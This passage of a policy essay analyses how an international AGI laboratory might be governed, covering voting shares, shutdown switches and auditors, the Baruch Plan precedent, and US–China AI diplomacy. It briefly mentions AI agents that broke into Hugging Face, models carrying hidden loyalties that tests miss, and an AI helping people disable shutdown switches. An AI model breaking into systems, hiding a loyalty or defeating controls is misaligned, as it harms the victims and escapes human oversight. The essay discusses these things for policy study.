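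Forethought lists several findings that would change its mind, such as that only a single project could protect its models from theft, or that regulation would fail to slow competing companies. A higher estimate of the risk from misalignment could also be enough. Someone who accepts Lifland's 75% risk estimate for a race could agree with everything Forethought says about coups and still want a monopoly.

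### One vote under a 52% charter

The usual remedy is a set of voting rules. Under Forethought's draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI, the American share of 52% would be enough to decide everything except a list of major questions:

| Decision | Vote needed | What the United States could do |
|---|---|---|
| Begin a training run, set the budget or appoint a director (none of them on the list) | More than half | Decide alone |
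| Change the limits on the values trained into the AI | Two-thirds | Block alone, or pass with 14.7 more points |
| Deploy a model or release its weights | Two-thirds | Block alone, or pass with 14.7 more points |
| Enforce the treaty against a member | Two-thirds | Block alone, even if it is the member accused |
| Amend the treaty | Two-thirds | Block alone, or pass with 14.7 more points |

Suppose the United States proposes that the AI should take orders from the American president in an emergency. The draft treaty lists loyalty to a single person as an example of what the limits on the AI's values should prevent, so the proposal would be a major decision. The other eight founders vote against it with their combined 15%. But other states have bought the 23% of equity that was for sale, and the United States persuades enough of them, perhaps with trade deals, to gain another 15 points and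 pass the proposal with 67%.

A head count of founders would have blocked the proposal, since only one founder in nine was in favour, but the treaty text doesn't include one. Without it, the closest allies of the United States can lose a vote even when they are unanimous.

The United States might not need anyone else's votes at first. If votes depended on the equity issued so far, it would hold 67.5% of them before the first sale, the same share as if companies had bought the whole 23%. The treaty text also lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, so the 10% reserved for outside countries might carry no votes either. That would raise the American share to 52/67, or about 78%.

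The simple-majority decisions may matter more. A director appointed by the United States could use an unreleased model for military planning, and the draft does not make clear whether that counts as deploying it. A vote to pause a training run would fail by 52 to 48 if the United States wanted to continue. Because enforcement needs two-thirds of the vote, the United States could also break the treaty and then veto any penalty. The draft could fix that last problem by barring an accused member from voting on its own case.

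MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because the median democratic leader is much less likely to want a dictatorship than one picked at random. But when one country has 52% of the votes, the median vote is always that country's, so the argument works only for decisions in which each founding country has one vote.

### Stricter voting rules

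Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough note drawn partly from conversations with language models, compares some alternatives from existing organisations. The International Monetary Fund requires 85% of the vote for amendments, which gives only the United States a veto. Under the 52% charter, an 85% rule would not quite protect the other founders, because if they all voted no, the remaining members would still have exactly 85%.

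ITER, the international fusion project, gives the EU 45% of the votes and every other member about 10%, but members must be unanimous to elect the director-general, agree the budget or amend the rules. If an AGI laboratory had a similar rule, no country could install its own director, but any member could paralyse the laboratory, which might be disastrous if it needed to act quickly.

In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes argue that all the major voting systems are unsatisfactory because it is hard to make decisions efficiently and also protect every member. They suggest quadratic voting, in which the price of votes rises with the square of the number bought, so ten votes cost a hundred times as much as one, but they acknowledge that it may be too unusual to adopt. It would also be risky for an AGI laboratory, because a government that expected to gain permanent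 control of the world would pay almost any price for votes.

An AI laboratory could avoid some of the conflict by making work easier to stop than to continue. For example, a third of the members could vote to pause a training run, while restarting it could require two-thirds. A hostile minority might pause the work for no good reason, but losing a few weeks would do little harm if the ban on unsanctioned projects were effective.

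### Keys, switches and sites

Votes matter only if the losing side obeys the result. MacAskill's plan to split the encrypted weights among the founders would protect them in storage, but a government that sent soldiers into a data centre running the model might still get a usable copy.

The shutdown switches are meant for that situation, so they would have to work while the people in the building were trying to disable them, possibly with the help of the most capable AI in the world. If a switch needs a signal from abroad to trigger it, they could defeat it fairly easily by cutting the cable. Chips that stop unless several founders keep renewing their permission would be safer, if engineers can make them secure.

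A shutdown switch also gives power to whoever holds it. If any one of the nine founders could shut down the project, and each had a 2% chance a year of doing so by mistake or for leverage (an invented figure), the chance of a shutdown would be about 17% a year. Requiring three founders to act together would make such shutdowns much rarer, but it would also give a government more time to seize the site.

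Dividing the data centres among countries would limit what a seizure could achieve. If half the project's computing power were in the United States and half in other founding countries, an American takeover would leave the others with as much of it as the Americans had. They could continue the work if they also had the model weights. However, the United States would probably have many more chips in its companies' ordinary data centres, and the former partners would now be racing each other.

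None of this would stop a director from misusing a model that the laboratory was already running, because the director would not have to steal anything. The laboratory would need to record what its leaders ask the models to do and have people outside the director's control read the records.

### Auditors, deadlines and shares

Auditors could also look for secret loyalties. A rule against them is of little use unless someone checks, and ordinary tests might miss a well-hidden loyalty. Each founder could send its own experts to examine the training data and monitor the training as it happened. Teams that distrusted each other would replace some of the scrutiny that competitors provide, but only as long as the laboratory let them in.

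Forethought thinks this weakness affects every internal control. A monopoly that promised openness can change its policy, whereas a company with rivals may lose customers if it hides its best products or builds biased ones. Forethought had seen no plan whose safeguards seemed close to strong enough to bind a project once it became very powerful.

Time limits have a similar problem. The Intelsat for AGI treaty would be temporary, because Forethought thinks people will design a lasting government better after more thought, with help from AI. But members could take up to five years after AGI to agree on permanent terms, and in a fast intelligence explosion the project might be unstoppable long before then. The draft does not specify what happens if they fail to agree. The United States would have a strong reason to delay if the old terms continued, whereas all the members would want a deal if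 the project lost its right to train models.

The treaty would also give other countries a share of the profits through 10% of the equity, half divided equally and half by population. If about 180 countries outside the founding group qualified, India would get about 1% of the equity and a very small country about 0.03%. These shares could be very valuable and would give governments less reason to attack the laboratory. But they would not help anyone resist it, and the project could stop paying if other countries no longer posed a threat to it.

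Access to AI itself would be better protection, because people could use it to defend themselves and to check what the laboratory was doing. Forethought suggests restricting a central project to the first stage of training and to safety tests. The project would have to share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access. The public would get much better AI than a secretive monopoly would offer. But a secret loyalty in the original model might spread to every company's version, and each company with a copy of the weights would be another place to steal them from.

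### Compared with the alternatives

The objection is weakest when the alternative is a single national project. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that an American project to build superintelligence would give a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. This would make a successful coup far more likely and leave democracy dependent on the goodwill and competence of those few people.

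The president might be able to create such a monopoly without a new law. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes that the Defense Production Act appears to let the president compel companies to accept contracts and control who gets scarce materials, which could amount to a ban on other frontier training. Lawyers dispute whether the Act goes that far. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the project prepare plans for responding to an internal power grab, but the president might control most of the people who would have to carry them out. An international laboratory could have the same domestic safeguards, plus foreign partners with keys, inspectors and a strong interest in stopping a coup.

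The partners themselves have to be reasonably trustworthy. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a global body and cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join a project, which is still high enough that the project would need voting rules and keys.

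A single company with a long lead would also be a poor alternative. Forethought points out that nobody designed corporate boards to control political power. The AI might obey the chief executive, who could outwit the board, make a deal with it or ignore it. The government would probably step in before that, but the result would be a national project set up in a hurry and without foreign partners.

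The objection that a monopoly laboratory would concentrate power is strongest when the alternative is several well-regulated companies with models of similar ability. None of them could easily dominate the others, their customers would have access to good AI, and rivals could expose a model that was secretly loyal to a person or group. MacAskill tentatively prefers an international project to regulated companies, but concentration of power is one of his main hesitations. A ban without a laboratory would also largely avoid the problem, because nobody would have the strongest systems.

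However, competition protects people only while the companies stay close in capability. If AI began to improve itself quickly, a lead of a few months could become decisive, leaving one company with a monopoly and no charter to restrain it. To prevent this, Forethought suggests making the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power (a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms) of its best one. This would spread power more evenly, but it would also give more companies the means to build dangerous AI, which a ban is supposed to prevent.

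## Whether the United States, China and others would agree and comply

Voting rules, keys and inspectors are useful only if governments accept them. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. An agreement would leave out most of the industry if the United States did not join, and if China stayed out, it would catch up while the agreement held everyone else back.

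### The Baruch Plan

Great powers have seriously discussed putting a dangerous technology under international ownership before. In 1946, the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and offered to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how that offer came about and why it failed.

The idea came from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, whose consultants included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The committee assumed that inspections alone would not work. It therefore proposed a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own all the raw material for bombs, run the mines and refineries, and have a monopoly on every activity with a military use, including weapons research. Countries could keep nuclear power stations. The plan is the closest precedent for MAGIC because it combined an international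 laboratory with a ban on rival projects.

Some details also resemble the newer plans. The authority would have spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. Power stations would have used "denatured" material, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could turn into a bomb. MacAskill similarly hopes that companies could keep building useful AI that is no good at AI research, though nobody has shown that such AI is impossible.

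President Truman then appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the UN that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He had made the plan harsher than Acheson and Lilienthal's version, which, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly by atomic attack, and no Security Council veto on atomic matters. He also returned mining and refining to private industry and put a survey of Soviet resources first.

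Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic bombs without putting atomic energy under international ownership. Countries with atomic bombs, which then meant only the United States, would destroy them within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the permanent members of the Security Council would keep their veto.

In the UN vote that December, ten countries supported the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. According to the essay *you need to know about the baruch plan*, the UN's atomic energy commission dissolved in 1952, and the IAEA, a much weaker body, was founded in 1957. The number of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

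### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think any of several problems could have defeated the Baruch Plan. One was that the Soviet Union would have revealed its mines and laboratories at the start, while the United States would have handed over its bombs only at the end and could have stopped partway. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, said that the Soviets' only two bargaining cards were their research and their uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue.

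Inspection was another obstacle, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. Stalin opposed letting foreign inspectors in, and had been fully committed to building a Soviet bomb since August 1945. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, expected the United States to control the international authority in practice.

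Few senior Americans wanted to give up the bomb either. The bomb made up for their smaller army in Europe, they hoped it would help in negotiations, and they expected to keep their monopoly for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up soon. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's scientific advisers, had warned in 1944 that a rival could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima.

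There were also avoidable mistakes, such as Baruch's insistence on abolishing the veto, which left him little room to compromise later. The veto barely mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. They think saving it would have required a much larger change, such as equal military strength on both sides or leaders who were far more afraid of an arms race.

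The same difficulties would affect an AI agreement, though the MIRI treaty avoids two of them. The United States and China would register their chips at the same time, so neither would have to disclose first, and each would keep a veto. This arrangement would weaken enforcement, and each government could still use the register to work out which of the other's buildings to attack.

Intelsat for AGI does worse on this test. Skobeltsyn only suspected that the atomic authority would be American, whereas a Chinese official could see in the draft treaty that the United States would have 52% of the vote. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports one team's conclusion that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

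### Treaties that rivals did sign

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required less than a ban on unsanctioned AGI projects would. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The five countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them, with a vague promise to disarm later. Nearly every country eventually joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three built nuclear weapons.

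According to an explanation Hatz reports, this treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed because by the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, so neither had much hope of winning an arms race, and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. On this view, a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like and see a benefit in mutual restraint.

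A similar bargain for AI would let the United States and China keep their frontier projects while denying advanced chips to everyone else. That would probably appeal to both and would limit the number of developers, but it would leave the two leading competitors racing each other.

The Biological Weapons Convention prohibited a whole class of weapons for everyone, but it had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. The R Street Institute says South Africa and Iraq also had secret programmes, and blames the difficulty of verification and the low cost of cheating. The lack of inspectors probably also made the convention easy to sign, which is a reason to be cautious about any agreement on superintelligence that governments accept quickly.

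The institute also cites as a warning the Washington Naval Treaty, which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed in 1922 to limit their battleships. It counts the treaty as a failure because Japan eventually left, but concedes that it appeared to work for about a decade. Ten years would be a great success for someone who wants time for safety research, provided that the first country to leave could not gain a decisive advantage before the others responded. That condition may be harder to meet with AI, because a project with enough chips might need only months, while a navy takes years to build.

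ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes the Baruch Plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, but cites a more hopeful precedent in the later SALT treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles. These did not fully succeed in reducing existing arsenals, but they led to treaties that cut them further. By the time of SALT, however, both sides had thousands of warheads and could count each other's missile silos by satellite. If rivals can agree only after both have the dangerous technology, an agreement on superintelligence would come too late.

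### How AI differs from the bomb

Zaidi and Dafoe list several reasons AI is harder to control than nuclear technology was in the 1940s. Governments owned nuclear technology then, and nobody knew whether it would be worth much commercially. Private companies build most AI, and it already matters to the whole economy, so a ban would have powerful opponents from the start.

The danger is also harder to see than that of nuclear weapons. Everyone knew what an atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima, while the risk of an AI accident can seem subtle or fantastic, and the evidence for it is more theoretical. The attack on Hugging Face gave governments a real example, but it did far less harm than the destruction of a city.

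The third problem is that AI has no known point at which further advances stop adding much to a country's security. Nuclear weapons do have one, because a country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from another thousand warheads. A government that agreed to stop at one level of AI would therefore still have a reason to want the next.

Conditions for an agreement are in some ways better than they were in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers were less directly opposed than the United States and the Soviet Union had been, and knew more about each other. The American lead is also smaller. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, whereas the MIRI team estimates that the nearest Chinese AI company is only about six months behind, and a more equal position might have helped in 1946. Also, neither country makes advanced chips entirely by itself.

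### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The first official American–Chinese talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved little. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted an end to export controls. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

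Interest revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call this the turning point. At a summit in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would cover best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors.

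Officials met again before a second summit, in Washington in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

After the summit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by the end of November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. Beijing calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The American name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, and the dialogue is about AI in general.

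According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel could still be valuable. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, a quick call might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. But someone in Washington would have to know about the break-in first, and OpenAI discovered its own role only after Hugging Face had begun to respond.

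### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The second promise is narrower because it covers only major actions.

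VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. The official Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), says Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, which also asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it.

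Even a vague understanding might make an accidental war less likely if generals on both sides took it seriously, but it would not limit what either country trains. Bessent said that it had nothing to do with competition, which is probably why the presidents could agree on it. MacCarthy and Schonander similarly argue that each side already thought the restraint in the 2024 nuclear statement was a good idea and would have kept to it whatever the other did. A halt in AI development is much harder, because each government would most like the other to stop while it continued.

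### What the two governments want

American AI policy is mostly voluntary for developers. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 lets them give the government up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before its release, and states that it creates no licensing system. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not directly mention testing.

Ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and its safer version, Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. Officials later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. Washington can evidently act quickly when it sees a security threat, but here it acted to keep a model from foreigners, and a shared laboratory would require giving them access.

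Trump's statements on regulating AI are mixed. VOA reports that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". However, Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He also spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that "whoever wins SI wins". These views are compatible with a modest agreement with China, but very hard to reconcile with an international body that owns the most advanced AI.

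Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). Neither step would require Chinese companies to slow down. Beijing's other projects would spread AI more widely. Chinese companies release most of their models openly. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish Beijing's World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials present as a way for countries to innovate together.

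Access to chips is what Beijing most clearly wants from Washington. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, including those on Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries, and China threatened countermeasures. Xi then greeted Trump at the airport with a hug. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks China needs to stop the escalation of export controls.

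The United States could offer China chips in exchange for limits on AI, but Singer rejects any deal of "chips for safety", and MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the talks. Without such a deal, Beijing would accept limits only if it feared the technology or wanted the United States to have limits too. Bessent says that China has been ordering few of the American chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own. If China succeeds, offering chips or threatening to withhold them will give Washington less leverage.

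Compliance would also depend on who is in office. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but Trump has about two years left, and an understanding between two presidents may not last after one leaves office. A treaty would last longer, but it needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate. Truman had Senate approval in mind when he chose Baruch to present the US plan for international control of atomic energy, and that choice contributed to the plan's failure.

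### When the leader would sign

Bessent says the United States is obviously ahead and must stay ahead. A government in that position may still gain by signing an agreement, depending on how dangerous it thinks the race is.

Suppose an American president sees an 80% chance of winning the race and considers a Chinese victory as bad as a catastrophe. The president thinks an agreement would remove the danger, and values the shared result at 70% of a clear American victory. These figures are invented. If q is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, racing is worth 0.8 × (1 − q) and an agreement is worth 0.7, so signing is better when q is above 12.5%.

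The president may also fear that China will cheat and win. If the chance of this is c, the agreement is worth only 0.7 × (1 − c), and the president has to be more worried about the race before signing makes sense. This table shows how large the risk of catastrophe would have to be:

| Chance of winning the race | No chance that China cheats and wins | 10% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Any risk, even zero | Any risk, even zero | 18% |
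| 80% | 13% | 21% | 39% |
| 95% | 26% | 34% | 48% |

A president who shared Dean Ball's risk estimate of 0.01% would sign only if the United States might well lose the race and China was unlikely to cheat. One who shared Lifland's estimate of 75% would sign in every case in the table. Most politicians are presumably somewhere in between, and inspections matter a great deal to their decision because better verification lowers the level of risk at which they would sign. If the United States has an 80% chance of winning, reducing the chance of successful cheating from 30% to 10% lowers that level from 39% to 21%.

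The same reasoning applies to the country that is behind. If China thought it had a 20% chance of winning, it would gain from almost any agreement that gave it a fair share. But terms that favor the United States can easily make an agreement unacceptable to China. If the terms locked in the American lead, so that China valued its share at only 10% of a victory, it would sign only if it thought the race had more than a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe.

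Governments do not always make these decisions in an orderly way. Zaidi and Dafoe describe officials in the Truman administration competing for control of atomic policy, a president who read only short briefings, and a negotiator who rewrote the plan for international control partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. But leaders' opinions also changed with events. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, had taken a hard line on the bomb but came to support international control when he found that having the bomb did not help him negotiate with the Soviets.

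Radical plans had a chance in 1946 because the bomb was spectacular and a terrible war had just discredited ordinary politics. The scientists who had built the bomb also organised campaigns for international control, and the press listened. AI researchers have begun to do the same. In a November 2026 essay, Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he could hardly imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Representative Yassamin Ansari shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, VOA reports.

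Public opinion can also work against an agreement. Many Americans in 1945 believed that the Soviets could not build the bomb unless someone gave them a single "atomic secret." Scientists repeatedly explained, with little success, that the basic physics was public, and opponents of international control kept appealing to the secret. Voters could make a similar mistake about AI if they assume that export controls will keep China behind for decades.

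### Talking without signing

Most of the American experts who want talks with China do not want a treaty. Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers a grand bargain to end AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable". He wants the two governments to discuss extreme risks, beginning with how to test for them. China now takes these risks more seriously than it did in 2024. The Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for them, and Jack Clark of Anthropic said its results were similar to his company's.

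MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, would also keep the talks technical. Each side would describe how it tests models for help with hacking or weapons and how it makes them reliable, without promising anything in return. They want senior officials to bring experts, to avoid a repeat of the Geneva meeting. Red lines might come later, once the two sides trust each other more.

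Others would go further. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, who hopes for agreements that put some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. The analyst Paul Triolo suggests a crisis mechanism with red lines on hacking, biological weapons and the theft of models. The R Street Institute, by contrast, fears that any talks could drift into binding limits. It wants the AI talks to have aims as modest as those of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which it says was valuable for communicating in a crisis. It also thinks the Treasury should not set technical standards for AI safety.

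The modest approach can start now, which is a great advantage. It suits dangers that both governments already recognise, such as terrorists using AI to make a weapon. It is much less useful against the danger of the race itself, because a company can adopt excellent tests and still build its next model as fast as possible.

Even technical cooperation has limits. Singer would not let either side reveal how it gets models to disclose sensitive information, or share the biological knowledge that makes the models dangerous. Hatz describes a study of nuclear safety cooperation, which found that sharing complex technology required a lot of trust because each country risked exposing its own secrets. The devices for verifying an AI treaty would raise the same problem. American and Chinese engineers could start by testing some of these devices together to learn whether they could trust the results,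 without either government having to promise a halt.

### What other countries could do

Britain is trying to lead the middle powers. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on common AI standards at its Manchester summit in November 2027, according to a Politico report relayed by Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. One person familiar with the discussions describes the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing", and another thinks success would be a huge victory for middle powers. But few people know what the pact would contain, and it would need the consent of both the United States and China.

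Countries other than the United States and China have about 10% of the computing power in the UN panel's estimate, so a ban that only they accepted would stop very little frontier development. Their main influence is over the supply chain, including the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories that make advanced chips.

Many of these countries have been moving closer to the United States. At a summit in June 2026, the Netherlands and Germany joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Taiwan endorsed its principles. The initiative's members have signed only a nonbinding declaration. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries agreed on a pro-growth approach to AI. Allies that wanted to use their chip industries to press for a ban would have to depart from these policies.

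Pax Silica could still help with enforcement. The State Department plans a system that would confirm the origin of chips and minerals and speed up their shipment, starting with a trial at Panama's ports. An inspectorate tracking every advanced chip would need similar records. China would also have to trust those records, so someone other than the American government would probably have to keep them.

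Poorer countries often have different priorities. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, was open to all 193 UN members. In the preparatory consultations, governments were the only group to put building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A treaty that offered poorer countries access to useful AI would be more likely to win wide support than one that offered only protection from a catastrophe. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offered access to civilian nuclear technology.

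Middle powers could also prepare the details of an agreement before the larger powers want one. Acheson and Lilienthal's committee had about two months to write its plan in 1946. British or South Korean officials could start a draft now and spend longer on it, with American and Chinese scientists advising them. They could then settle the order of the agreement's steps before the American or Chinese government has a position to defend.
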